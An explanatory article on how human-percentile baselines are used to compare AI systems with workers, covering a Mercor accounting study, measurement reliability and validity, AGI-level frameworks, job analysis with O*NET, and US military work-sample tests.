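# Human-percentile baselines for comparing AI with workers in real occupations

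## What it means to say an AI matches a 90th-percentile worker

A human baseline is a set of scores from people who did the same tasks as an AI system. Researchers, AI companies and journalists use such baselines to compare a system with workers, saying, for example, that it writes like a median copywriter or codes better than 90% of programmers. These comparisons rely on percentile rank, the percentage of people in a stated group whom a given score exceeds. Teachers and personnel psychologists have long given percentile ranks to people who take tests. Ranking a machine against a whole occupation is newer, and the measurements behind such rankings are often weak. *Model Evaluations Need Rigorous and Transparent Human Baselines* (Wei et al., 2025) reviewed 113 human baselines from evaluations of foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind most current AI systems) and found shortcomings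 in the methods.

*Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, October 2026) reported that on medium-length, well-defined accounting tasks, the leading AI models are now faster and more accurate than junior accountants, including the best one in the study. Barton is a researcher at Mercor, a company that recruits experts and sells data made with their help. Mercor hired 12 certified public accountants with an average of about five and a half years of experience. Each worked through four month-end closes, the routine in which an accountant settles a company's books for the month. They had to find the right numbers in working files, do the arithmetic and deliver a table of results. The accountants averaged about 37%, with scores from 0% to about 90%, and most attempts took between half an hour and three hours. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts and never needed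 more than ten minutes.

The model beat all 12 accountants. Barton draws no percentile from this result, but a reader could easily infer that the model ranks above the 90th percentile of accountants. A reader who does so is making unstated assumptions about six things: which workers are being compared, which work is being compared, what counts as a good score, what tools and time people had, how the tasks combine into one result, and how uncertain that result is.

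### The six parts of a percentile claim

The reference population is the group the claim is about, such as everyone employed as an accountant in the United States. The baseline sample is the people who actually took the test, here a dozen whom one company hired. The two groups can differ a good deal, and even the name of the population matters. Mercor's task writers expected an average score of 30% from a junior accountant and 55% from a mid-level one, so the expected score for a licensed accountant with five and a half years of experience nearly doubles if she is classed as mid-level rather than junior.

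The test covered only part of an accountant's work, leaving out client communication and working out what to ask in the first place. Participants did simplified versions of tasks from a Mercor benchmark, whose writers had tried to stump AI models by including many requirements that were realistic but hard to spot. The scoring made missing one more damaging, since a single overlooked number could make much of a table wrong. One of the task writers told Barton that "the conditions and the scoring are what drove the results". A marking scheme that gave more credit for sound method might have narrowed the gap between the accountants and the model, and might have changed how the accountants ranked against each other.

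The accountants worked without AI, without colleagues to ask and without the background knowledge that builds up in a job. Barton at least reports these conditions. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Only 49 of the reports gave a human baseline, and only one stated a time limit for the people tested.

Four closes give each person four scores, and the same answers can produce different percentiles depending on the rule chosen to combine those scores. If one accountant scores 50% on every close and another gets two perfect and two completely wrong, they have the same average. The second accountant ranks higher when the rule counts fully correct closes, while the first ranks higher when it uses each person's worst close.

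Even if the comparison were otherwise sound and Mercor had drawn its 12 accountants at random from the whole profession, the model's percentile would still be uncertain. A system at the 80th percentile would outscore all 12 about 7% of the time (0.8 to the 12th power), and one at the 90th percentile would do so 28% of the time. Because the model got a perfect score, the test also can't show how far above the accountants it is.

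Some reporting standards now ask for much of this information. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), written for evaluations of chemical and biological risk, calls for the number of human participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited and how long they had. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) also asks how evaluators kept the human and model conditions comparable. A developer who followed both would still need to name a population that the participants can represent before making a percentile claim.

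### Scores, error and the normal curve

Percentile ranks are often illustrated with the normal curve, the symmetrical bell shape that many test scores roughly follow. Its width is the standard deviation, a measure of how far scores typically lie from the mean. A z-score is the number of standard deviations a score lies above or below the group's mean. On a normal curve, the median worker has a z-score of 0, the 90th-percentile worker 1.28, and the 99th-percentile worker 2.33. If accountants' scores on a test are normally distributed with a mean of 60 points and a standard deviation of 15, the 90th-percentile accountant scores about 79. Real scores may not follow the curve, especially on a test where many people score near zero.

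The curve also shows how combining tasks changes a system's percentile. If people's results on two tasks are unrelated, a system at the 90th percentile on each is above the 96th percentile on their average, because few people are that good at both. Being at the 90th percentile on every task is therefore different from being at the 90th percentile overall, and the gap widens as more unrelated tasks are added.

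No test measures a worker perfectly. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, give the classical formula in a primer on measurement theory:

X = T + E

Here X is the observed score, T is the true score (the person's average over endless repetitions of the test), and E is the error from things such as luck, tiredness or an unusually harsh marker. Reliability is the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from true differences between people, which is the variance of T divided by the variance of X. If true scores have a standard deviation of 8 points and errors have one of 6, the variances are 64 and 36, so the reliability is 64/100, or 0.64. With that much error, a fair number of the people in the top tenth on Monday would drop out of it if they retook the test on Tuesday.

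A test can be perfectly reliable and still measure the wrong thing, so validity matters too. Validity is how far evidence supports the meaning that someone gives to a score. Peh and colleagues stress that it is a property of the interpretation, never of the test alone. Barton's results are decent evidence that a model can close a simplified set of books, but much weaker evidence about accountants' work in general.

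### Better than most workers, or good enough for the job

A percentile claim is norm-referenced, meaning it ranks a score among other people's scores. A criterion-referenced claim compares the score with a fixed standard, such as whether a manager could use the work. People often infer one from the other, which can mislead in either direction. In an occupation where nearly everyone is competent, the 20th-percentile worker does the job well. On Mercor's closes, where the average was 37%, an accountant could beat most of the others and still produce a table that no client should rely on.

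Setting a criterion takes judgement about what people can do, but it doesn't require ranking workers. In the Angoff method, which licensing bodies use to set pass marks, judges picture a candidate who is only just competent and estimate the probability that this person would succeed on each task. The pass mark is the sum of the judges' average estimates across the tasks. If the averages for four tasks are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, a candidate has to get three of the four right.

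Several recent studies of AI at work are criterion-referenced. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) gathered thousands of workers' evaluations of AI output on more than 3,000 labour-market tasks. The workers had experience in the job and rated the output from 1 to 9, where 7 meant it was usable without edits. Fortune (2026) reported that models reached a 7 on roughly 65% of tasks by late 2025. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that staff at their own research organisation, Epoch AI, do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. They held the results to the standards they expect of human work. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

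The two figures match by coincidence, since one is the share of tasks with usable output and the other is an average score against a rubric. Converting either into a percentile would require scores from a range of workers on the same scale. The figures may still be more useful to an employer than a percentile.

### Two frameworks that measure AI by percentiles

Google DeepMind researchers have twice proposed using percentiles to measure AI progress in general. In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) set out a scale called Levels of AGI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system at least as capable as a person at most tasks. An "Emerging" system equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. A "Competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one the 90th, and an "Exceptional" one (originally "Virtuoso") the 99th, while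 a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. "Skilled" means having the skill in question, so English writing is compared only with that of literate adults fluent in English. Each level has a narrow version, which covers a clearly scoped set of tasks, and a general version, which covers most cognitive tasks. In September 2023 the researchers rated ChatGPT Emerging overall, but already Competent at short essays and simple coding.

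Morris and colleagues criticized an older definition of AGI for leaving unclear which tasks and which people it meant. Their own scale specifies the people, at least in outline, but leaves the tasks open. They proposed no benchmark and declined to set the proportion of tasks a system must pass. They also left open whether the people in the comparison may use tools, including AI, and sensibly noted that a driver without any modern safety aids is a poor baseline for a self-driving car.

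"Levels of AGI" shows how easily the reference population can shift. The paper rates the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because it makes better pictures than most people can draw. That places DALL-E 2 above the median of all adults. The Expert level requires reaching the 90th percentile of people who can draw, which is a much higher standard, and the paper offers no measurements against it, though it calls its ratings approximate.

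*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions such as planning, problem solving, and social cognition. Evaluators would test a system on many unpublished tasks for each faculty. A large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education would do the same tasks, with the same instructions, response format and tools. The system's position on each faculty would be the percentage of the sample it outperforms.

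This claim is much better specified than "90th percentile of skilled adults". It names a population and the conditions, and it calls for error estimates that cover the quality of the tasks, whether they isolate the intended faculty, and the randomness of AI output. Combining results across faculties is still awkward. Burnell and colleagues describe a system above the median on all ten faculties as able to match at least half of the sample. This is correct for each faculty separately, but not for all ten together. If the ten abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. Abilities are correlated in people, so the real share is larger, but it is still well short of half.

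Neither framework gives a system's percentile among accountants at accounting, partly because of the population each uses for comparison. Suppose accountants average two standard deviations above adults in general on a bookkeeping test, with the same spread of scores. A system at the 90th percentile of all adults, 1.28 standard deviations above their mean, is then 0.72 below the accountants' mean, or at about their 24th percentile. *Levels of AGI* avoids this problem by counting only people with the skill, but that group can include people who don't use it for a living. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a different comparison, the "well-educated adult", who may have no accounting experience.

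The tests differ too, and financial knowledge appears in the 2026 taxonomy only as one small item under memory. People who reason well on tests also tend to do somewhat better at work, but that pattern comes from people with human training, and a model may be excellent at one and poor at the other. Burnell and colleagues write that researchers still need to establish how each faculty relates to performance on practical tasks, and they warn against using cognitive tests as a substitute for trials on the actual workflow.

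### From a score to a decision

Michael Kane, a theorist of educational testing, developed a way to check claims like these. He treats validation as an argument with four inferences, and a score supports a conclusion only if every inference leading to that conclusion holds.

Scoring turns a performance into a number. *Validation of educational assessments*, in a summary of the framework, gives the assumption behind this step as the score capturing the key aspects of what the person did. The evidence for it includes how evaluators tested their scoring options and trained their raters. In the accounting study, the question is whether one missed figure should lower the score so much.

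Generalisation is the inference from the score on these tasks to performance on all the similar tasks that the evaluator might have set. Four closes are a small sample for this inference, because people who do well on one task often do less well on the next. This pattern is called person-by-task interaction, and Peh and colleagues call its large size the most important empirical result for performance assessment. Adding tasks improves reliability, but each extra task helps less than the one before. If a single close had a reliability of 0.3, four comparable closes would together reach 0.63 and ten would reach 0.81. Adding tasks is not enough to support a percentile claim, which also has to generalise from the people in the baseline sample to the reference population.

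Extrapolation is the step from performance on the test to performance on the job. The accounting result is weaker here because the test left out clients and colleagues, and the evidence for this step has to come from outside the test, for example from comparing scores with performance at work. The whole argument has to be made again for an AI system, because evidence that a test predicts how well accountants do their jobs is evidence only about accountants. Someone who passes a hard test of closing the books has probably also learned when to call the client, because people learn the two together, but a model could have the first skill without the second.

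The last inference goes from expected performance to a decision, and *A contemporary approach to validity arguments* treats a defensible decision as the purpose of any assessment. Barton's figures already help with one part of such a decision, the cost: each rubric criterion met cost $0.21 for the model and $10.35 for the accountants. A firm that wants to hand its month-end closes to a model would also need to know how often the model gets a close wrong on the firm's own messy files, who would notice, and what the mistake would cost, none of which a percentile rank measures. Although the model had a perfect score, Barton wrote that the results do not mean accountants are replaceable.

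## Job analysis: finding out what an occupation consists of

Mercor's 12 accountants each closed four sets of books, but their scores don't show what share of accounting work the month-end close is. Measuring that share takes a job analysis, a systematic study of which tasks make up a job, how often workers do them and how much they matter. Personnel psychologists have long used job analyses to decide what belongs in a hiring test. A percentile claim about an occupation needs one for the same reason, since without it "better than 90% of accountants" only means better at the tasks an evaluator happened to choose.

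### Methods for describing a job

The usual method is the task inventory. An analyst watches people work, interviews them and reads their manuals, then writes down each task as a short statement such as "maintain inventory records". Experienced workers and supervisors check the list for gaps and duplicates. A larger sample of job holders then marks the tasks they do and rates each one, usually for frequency and importance and sometimes for difficulty or time spent. The analyst averages the ratings, drops tasks that hardly anyone does and groups the rest into broader duties. Different scales can rank the same tasks differently. A clerk who opens the post every morning and prepares the annual accounts will rate the post as far more frequent, even if the accounts take more of her time.

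The critical incident technique starts from events instead of a list. Flanagan (1954) described it in *The critical incident technique*, and it grew out of a wartime programme for selecting American aircrews. The analyst asks people who know the work to recall occasions when someone did it notably well or badly, and to describe what led up to the event, what the person did and what came of it. The analyst sorts the incidents into categories and keeps collecting until new ones stop adding anything. In bookkeeping, an incident might be a clerk who phoned a supplier before paying an invoice with new bank details, and so stopped a fraud. In an inventory, that call would probably come under "check documents", which doesn't show why it mattered. But people remember dramatic events best, and the incidents give little idea of a normal week. *The Critical Incident Technique in Job Behavior Research*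 treats the technique as a possible complement to task analysis, which seems right.

Functional job analysis, which the American psychologist Sidney Fine developed in the mid-twentieth century, makes different jobs comparable. A trained analyst rewrites each task in a standard form that gives the worker's action, its object, the tools and the intended result. The analyst then rates the task on three scales: data, people and things. Copying figures is near the bottom of the data scale, and analysing them is higher. On the people scale, taking instructions is low and negotiating is high. A bookkeeper and a laboratory technician can therefore have the same data rating even if they share no tasks.

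Most AI researchers skip these steps and use O*NET, a free database of occupations that the US Department of Labor sponsors. According to *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), it covers about 1,000 occupations and some 19,000 tasks, each belonging to one occupation. The tasks map to about 2,000 "detailed work activities" that different occupations share, and these are grouped into 332 intermediate activities and then 41 general ones. For each task, O*NET gives the share of surveyed workers who called it relevant to their job, how important they found it on average, and how often they did it.

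O*NET OnLine's *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* lists 28 tasks, 13 of them "core" and the rest "supplemental". O*NET labels a task supplemental if it scores low on importance or if too few workers call it relevant. Payroll has the second-highest importance score on the list, 93 out of 100, so it is supplemental because too few workers call it relevant. An older US government career guide of the same title helps explain why: the occupation includes both bookkeepers who keep a whole company's books and clerks who handle only certain accounts. A percentile among "bookkeeping clerks" therefore pools people who may have few tasks in common.

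### How far to trust the ratings

Dierdorff and Wilson (2003), in *A Meta-Analysis of Job Analysis Reliability*, combined 299 reliability estimates from 46 studies. On a scale where 1 is perfect consistency, agreement between raters averaged 0.77 for specific tasks and 0.61 for general activities such as supervising others. When the same people rated the same job again, on average six and a half weeks later, their two sets of ratings correlated at 0.69.

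The averages come from studies with very different numbers of raters and tasks, so Dierdorff and Wilson also adjusted them to common numbers of each. With 25 raters and 100 tasks, reliability was 0.70 for ratings of importance, 0.49 for frequency and 0.45 for time spent. With five raters, it fell to 0.43 for importance and 0.23 for time spent, so an evaluator who asks five clerks how they divide their week is collecting mostly noise. With 25 raters and 100 tasks, professional analysts reached 0.91 and job holders 0.61, though the analysts' figure comes from only ten estimates.

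*Effects of Descriptor Specificity and Observability on Incumbent Work Analysis Ratings* (Dierdorff and Morgeson, 2009) examined ratings by 47,137 job holders in more than 300 occupations. The ratings were less reliable, and depended more on the individual rater, when people judged something vague and hard to observe, such as a personality trait, instead of a task.

Some of this disagreement reflects real differences in the work. A bookkeeper who runs a firm's accounts alone and a clerk who only pays suppliers should give different answers, and an average of the two would describe neither job. Raters can also agree and all be wrong. *Social and Cognitive Sources of Potential Inaccuracy in Job Analysis* (Morgeson and Campion, 1997) lists 16 possible sources of error, including social influence on the raters. According to *Job Analysis Ratings and Criterion-Related Validity*, researchers have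 mostly inferred accuracy from agreement, without checking the ratings against outside evidence. Such a check is often possible for office work, because accounting software logs what clerks do and when.

### Turning a task list into a test

In personnel selection, a test is "defensible" if the employer can show a court or regulator that it reflects the job. Four US federal agencies set out how to show this in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978. Employers had to provide this proof when a test rejected one racial, ethnic or sex group at a much higher rate than another. To defend such a test by its content, an employer needed a job analysis that identified the important work behaviours, and had to show that the test covered a representative sample of them. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional associations publish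 jointly, likewise call for a close link between a test's content and the requirements of the job.

AI benchmarks that aren't used for hiring fall outside these rules, but their developers could still follow the same practice. A reader should be able to trace every question to a task, and every weight to some evidence about the job. A test blueprint makes this possible by listing the tasks and setting each one's share of the test.

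The table below shows two blueprints for a 40-question test, both based on five tasks from the O*NET list. The importance scores come from O*NET, and the hours are invented for a clerk who works 160 hours a month and does only these tasks.

| Task | Importance | Hours a month (invented) | Questions, weighted by time | Questions, weighted by importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match order forms with invoices | 78 | 72 | 18 | 7 |
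| Code documents | 83 | 48 | 12 | 8 |
| Reconcile bank records | 85 | 24 | 6 | 8 |
| Prepare payroll | 93 | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| Complete tax and other government forms | 79 | 4 | 1 | 8 |

Suppose an AI system gets 95% of the questions right on matching and coding, 80% on reconciling, and 50% on payroll and forms. It scores about 88% on the first test and 73% on the second. Its percentile could also rise or fall, depending on how clerks do on the same questions.

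The importance weights are nearly equal because workers rate almost every task on the list as important. Analysts sometimes multiply time by importance. Here that would produce almost the same test as time alone, since the hours differ by a factor of 18 and the importance scores by a factor of less than 1.2. Tomlinson and colleagues stretched the importance scale so that each extra point on its original range of 1 to 5 doubles a task's weight. Their rule would give payroll ten questions instead of nine when applied to these five tasks.

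The right weighting depends on the purpose. An evaluator who wants to know how much of the clerks' working time a system could take over should weight tasks by time, and should measure the hours because people's estimates of them are unreliable. There is more reason to weight by importance when deciding whether to trust a system with the whole job. Either way, the evaluator first has to remove overlap from the task list. O*NET has one statement about reconciling discrepancies in records and another about reconciling bank transactions, so reconciling would count twice. The top-rated task, operating computers with accounting software, is hardly a separate task, because clerks use the software for most of the others.

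### What a list of tasks leaves out

Tomlinson and colleagues acknowledge that breaking an occupation into activities misses the "connecting glue" between them. O*NET OnLine's figures for bookkeeping clerks show how important that glue is. Clerks rated the importance of organising, planning and prioritising their work at 68, compared with 53 for analysing data. About 35% said they have a lot of freedom to set their tasks, priorities or goals, and another 34% said they have some. Yet none of the occupation's 28 task statements is about deciding what to do first. People also don't make that decision in a test that gives them one assignment at a time.

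Coordination is missing for similar reasons. Two-thirds of the clerks reported constant contact with other people, and clerks often resolve a mismatch between an invoice and an order by calling the warehouse. They also know unwritten details, such as which supplier tends to bill twice and which manager approves expenses without reading them. A clerk who posts a cost to the wrong account in March may have to find the error herself in December, whereas a test usually ends before a mistake causes any problems.

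A task inventory does worst on rare events with serious consequences. A clerk might receive a fraudulent payment request once a year, and it might cost more than the clerk earns. To estimate how often the US workforce does each activity, Tomlinson and colleagues counted a task done yearly or less as one occurrence a year, and a task done at least hourly as 2,080. A test weighted by those counts would include 2,080 questions on the hourly task for each question on the yearly task.

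Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* that O*NET's list of skills focuses on what distinguishes one adult worker from another and omits the basic capacities that nearly all adults share. This omission matters mainly for AI systems, which may lack a capacity that an employer can safely leave out of a hiring test for people.

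A test blueprint can include prioritizing, dealing with colleagues and rare events if the evaluator simulates them. Airlines put pilots through engine failures in simulators because almost none will occur during a real check flight. A bookkeeping test could likewise give participants an overfull inbox and let them choose what to do first, have an actor play the warehouse manager, and include a fraudulent request among the routine invoices. The critical incident technique is a good source of such scenes. The evaluator can report the results on them separately, so that a hundred correctly matched invoices don't obscure one disastrous payment.

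This answers the objection well for prioritising, coordination and rare events, although people who know they are taking a test will be more suspicious of odd invoices than they would be at work. It works less well for the rest. An evaluator can give everyone background notes about the company, but that puts unwritten knowledge into writing, the form a language model handles best. Responsibility over a year is even harder to simulate. Participants could return to the same books every week for a month or two and deal with their own earlier mistakes, but few studies could afford this.

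### How AI studies use O*NET

O*NET gives AI researchers a common vocabulary for describing work, and OpenAI used it when choosing occupations for its GDPval benchmark. Other studies assign numbers to whole occupations, and readers can easily mistake these numbers for levels of performance.

Tomlinson and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, measured where people find AI useful. They took 200,000 anonymised US conversations with the company's Copilot chatbot from January to September 2024, and had a language model label the O*NET activities in each. They then gave every occupation an applicability score:

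applicability = sum over the occupation's activities of (use × completion × scope × weight)

Use is 1 if the activity makes up at least 0.05% of Copilot activity and 0 otherwise. Completion is the share of conversations in which the chatbot finished the user's task, as judged by another language model. Scope is the share in which it showed it could help with at least a moderate part of the activity. Weight is the activity's importance in the occupation. For example, if a job has two equally weighted activities, one of which never comes up in Copilot, and the other has a completion rate of 0.8 and a scope of 0.5, the job scores 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.2.

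Financial clerks, the group that includes bookkeepers, scored 0.24. This score doesn't mean that Copilot could do 24% of their work or that it outperformed 24% of them. Tomlinson and colleagues advise using the scores only to compare occupations, because the figures depend heavily on the 0.05% cut-off. They also measured the share of workers for whom at least half of their tasks, weighted by importance, appear in the data. That share is close to 0% if a task must account for 1% of chat activity to count, and close to 100% if 0.01% is enough. Average applicability also rose during the nine months, mainly because people were bringing the chatbot a wider range of tasks, so an occupation's score can go up without the AI improving. The scores are also out of date, because the models behind Copilot have improved a great deal since 2024.

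In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) tested models on BusinessCaseBench, a set of 615 questions from business-school cases. Another model graded the answers against checklists drawn from the instructors' solutions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 met 88% of the criteria on average, but it met every criterion on only about half of the questions. The researchers also matched the questions to O*NET activities and reported a score for each occupation.

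The benchmark matches some occupations well. It covers five of the six activities relevant to credit analysts, but only two of the eight for accounting clerks, whose score of 0.85 is based on just 11 questions. An activity needs only three questions to count as covered. Sales managers and purchasing coordinators have the same score, 0.83, because both scores come from the same 117 questions about analysing business or financial data. Patel and colleagues publish the coverage beside each score and call the mapping indicative. They also note that a model gets the whole case in one prompt, with no chance to ask for clarification, negotiate or answer for the result. They didn't give the questions to any workers, so percentiles can't be calculated even for occupations with high coverage.

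*Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026) places tasks on a scale between execution, which means producing something such as a draft or a calculation, and evaluation, which means judging whether it is right. A language model scored all 19,265 task statements in O*NET without seeing the job titles. Four people then scored a random 200 of them. Their scores differed from one another by an average of 24 points out of 100. The reliability of a single person's scores was only 0.48, compared with 0.79 for the average of all four. The model's scores correlated at 0.81 with that average.

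Gan's distinction is useful for checking whether a test blueprint leaves out part of the job. Bookkeeping clerks rate checking figures and documents at 92 for importance, so a test in which they only produce entries, and never look for errors in someone else's, omits a central part of their work. The execution score doesn't measure quality, since a worker can do a pure execution task well or badly. Gan also had a model predict from task descriptions which tasks AI could do to a professional standard, but no system attempted the tasks.

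Prunty and colleagues came closer to matching systems with jobs. They asked 410 employees in six fields how much various mental capabilities, such as memory and planning, matter for their work, and combined the answers with capability profiles of six AI systems to produce suitability scores. The employees weighted the capabilities relative to one another, so a high score means that a system is strong in the capabilities that matter most to the job, but not necessarily strong enough to do it. Prunty and colleagues recommend using the scores to choose which tasks to try the system on in a pilot.

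## Work-sample tests: measuring people on pieces of the job

In a work-sample test, people do the tasks chosen in the test blueprint instead of answering multiple-choice questions about them. Everyone does the same piece of the job under the same conditions, and examiners score the results on one scale. A secretary, for example, might type a document, file some papers and complete a form. Work samples are about as close as a test can come to the job itself, but they are slow and expensive, so large studies that use them are rare.

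The US military used work-sample tests in the 1980s in its Job Performance Measurement project. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991), written by a committee of scientists who advised the project, describes how the tests worked and what the results were.

### How the military built its tests

In 1980 the Department of Defense told Congress that it had been mis-scoring its entrance test, the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery. The mistake had inflated the scores of weaker applicants, and since 1976 about 250,000 people had enlisted who would normally have failed. Congress wanted to know how well they were doing their jobs. The department couldn't tell, because the services had mostly checked entrance scores against grades in training. That year it started a project to measure job performance, which cost many millions of dollars and collected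 data from more than 15,000 troops.

The Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps chose about 30 of their more than 900 specialties, including rifleman, jet engine mechanic and air traffic controller. They tested people in their first tour of duty who had at least six months in the job, so the reference population was junior personnel. The researchers tried to choose the participants themselves, since managers can distort the sample when they decide whom to send. Out-of-date records and ships that left port without warning made this difficult.

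Test developers started with a job analysis to choose the tasks. For the Navy radioman test, trainers and supervisors cut a list of 500 tasks to 124, which 500 radiomen and 500 supervisors then rated. The final test had 22 tasks.

Cost, danger and time also limited which parts of the job people performed in the tests. The Marine Corps had about four hours to test 13 areas of an infantryman's duties. Digging a fighting hole would have taken up two-thirds of the 368 minutes needed to test tactics in full, so Marines weren't asked to dig one. The services also left out most live firing. Air Force mechanics explained some procedures to an examiner, with the equipment in front of them, instead of performing them, because a mistake could have wrecked an engine.

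The Marine Corps drew its infantry subtasks partly at random, but experts picked the tasks for most of the other tests. The National Research Council preferred random draws within categories of task, because only random selection gives an estimate for the whole job with a known margin of error. Many test developers feared that random selection would leave out something essential, and that officials would reject a test that didn't look like the job.

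Testing everyone under the same conditions took some planning. Marine riflemen rotated through 14 stations, seven indoors and seven in the field, spending at most 30 minutes at each. Every station was out of sight and earshot of the others. Examiners changed stations from day to day to stay alert. Examiners who had been supervisors had to unlearn the habit of correcting mistakes and showing people how to do the task.

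Examiners marked each step of a task "go" or "no go". Inspecting a grenade launcher, for example, included pointing the weapon down range, putting the selector on "safe" and removing the magazine. A task score was usually the share of steps the person got right. The total combined the task scores, so strong tasks could offset weak ones. In an example from the National Research Council, a tank crewman who does badly with the cannon can make up for it with the radio and navigation.

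Medical schools have run into the risks of such scoring in the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), which dates from 1975. Candidates move through a series of stations. At some of them, an examiner with a checklist watches the candidate deal with an actor who presents the same history to everyone. Peh and colleagues cite one school's data in which many candidates with high overall marks had missed actions essential to patient safety. Some licensing exams now fail a candidate for certain critical errors, whatever the total mark.

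### What the military found

The Navy had two examiners watch each of 26 machinist's mates do 11 tasks in a ship's engine room. The examiners' total scores correlated at 0.99. Judges rarely agree this closely when rating quality, but these examiners only had to check whether a sailor had done each step. The sailors' performance was much less consistent, with an average correlation of only 0.19 between scores on two tasks, so a sailor who was good at reading the gauges could easily be poor at dealing with a breakdown.

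Cheaper measures were imperfect substitutes for the hands-on tests. According to the National Research Council, scores on written tests of job knowledge had correlations with hands-on scores of 0.35 to 0.61, depending on the job. For machinist's mates, the correlation was 0.43, or 0.55 after correcting for error in both tests. Job-specific ratings in the Army correlated more weakly with hands-on scores, at 0.18 to 0.28. The average gap between Black and nonminority personnel was also larger on the written knowledge tests (0.78 standard deviations) than on the hands-on tests (0.36), although the data were thin.

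Average hands-on scores also rose with time in service at every level of aptitude, across 7,093 people in 23 jobs. An AI system with a fixed score would therefore have a higher percentile among first-year personnel than among those with three years of service, and a study that recruited mostly newcomers would overstate how well the system compares with the workforce as a whole.

### How many tasks a ranking needs

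In the classical formula X = T + E, all error goes into one term. Generalisability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, splits that term by source, so that a test designer can see whether to add tasks, examiners or something else. When everyone does the same tasks and the same raters mark all of them, the generalisability coefficient is:

G = V(p) / [V(p) + V(pt)/t + V(pr)/r + V(e)/(t × r)]

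V(p) is the variance from lasting differences between people, V(pt) is the variance from the person-by-task interaction, V(pr) is the variance from raters being more lenient with some people than with others, and V(e) is the remaining variance. t and r are the numbers of tasks and raters. The result is read like a reliability, where 1 means that another set of tasks and raters would rank people the same way.

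Suppose lasting differences between people make up 20% of the variance in scores on a single task, and the other 80% averages out as tasks are added. With five tasks, lasting differences make up 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80/5), or 0.56, of the variance in average scores. The table below also includes an imaginary worker whose long-run average equals the 90th-percentile score. If errors are normally distributed, about two-thirds of her results would fall within the range in the last column.

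| Tasks | Reliability | Where her percentile would usually fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 65th to 99th |
| 5 | 0.56 | 73rd to 97th |
| 16 | 0.80 | 80th to 96th |
| 30 | 0.88 | 83rd to 95th |

Even 30 tasks leave a fairly wide range, and one result in three would fall outside it.

The invented 20% is close to what the Navy found with its test for machinist's mates, which had a coefficient of 0.19 for one task and 0.72 for 11. The National Research Council put the figure for 18 tasks at 0.80. The Marine Corps tested 150 infantrymen on 35 scored units at two bases and got coefficients of 0.81 and 0.78. Raters contributed almost no error in either study. The committee had feared that 10 to 15 tasks would be far too few, and some members were surprised that the tests did so well. The tests did well partly because each task had many scored steps, which carry more information than a single right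 or wrong answer.

Extra raters are therefore a poor use of money when the scoring is this clear. In Brennan's example from educational testing, the person-by-task variance was 0.493 and the variance between raters was 0.003. Five tasks with three raters each gave a coefficient of 0.73, while ten tasks with one rater gave 0.82 and required a third fewer marks.

Sometimes the day and the observer cause more measurement error than the choice of task. *Generalizability Theory and Military Performance Measurements* (Shavelson, 1991) uses invented data for five soldiers who are timed as they load, clear and unload a revolver. Their times are almost perfectly consistent across tasks, with a reliability of 0.99, but their standing also depends on the day and on who times them. With a single task, day, test station and observer, Shavelson's variance figures give a coefficient of only about 0.41.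 An evaluator who had checked only consistency across tasks would have been far too confident in the scores.

These coefficients apply only when everyone does the same tasks. If some people get an easier set than others, the differences in difficulty add to the error, and the Navy's coefficient for 11 tasks falls from 0.72 to 0.65. AI evaluators have the same problem when they compare a system's score on a new version of a benchmark with human scores from an old one.

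### How well work samples predict performance at work

Even if a test ranks people reliably, they may rank differently at work. Personnel psychologists measure the link with a validity coefficient, the correlation between test scores and some measure of job performance. Their best estimate for work samples has fallen since Schmidt and Hunter (1998), in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, gave 0.54, the highest figure for any method in their review. Roth, Bobko and McFarland (2005), in *A Meta-Analysis of Work Sample Test Validity*, estimated 0.33. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, kept that figure, which put work samples behind structured interviews at 0.42 and job knowledge tests at 0.40.

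The estimate for work samples fell because the evidence improved. Schmidt and Hunter had relied on a narrative review from 1974, whereas Roth and colleagues found 54 studies. The average correlation in those studies was 0.26, or 0.33 after correcting for error in the measures of job performance.

Estimates for several other methods fell for a different reason. Employers don't hire the applicants who do worst in selection, so studies of existing staff can cover a narrower range of ability than the applicant pool. This weakens the correlation, and researchers used to correct for it by raising their estimates, often by around 40%. Sackett and colleagues argue that most of these corrections were much too large, because most employers had hired their staff by some method other than the test under study. Removing the corrections helped lower the estimate for cognitive ability tests from 0.51 to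 0.31. Roth and colleagues had made no such correction for work samples, so this change didn't affect their estimate. Some psychologists still think the 2022 revision went too far.

A coefficient of 0.33 helps an employer choose between applicants, but it only weakly supports a percentile claim. If test scores and job performance both follow the normal curve, people at the 90th percentile on the test perform on average at about the 66th percentile at work. Only about 18% of them are in the top tenth at work, and about a third are below the median. With the old figure of 0.54, the average would be about the 76th percentile.

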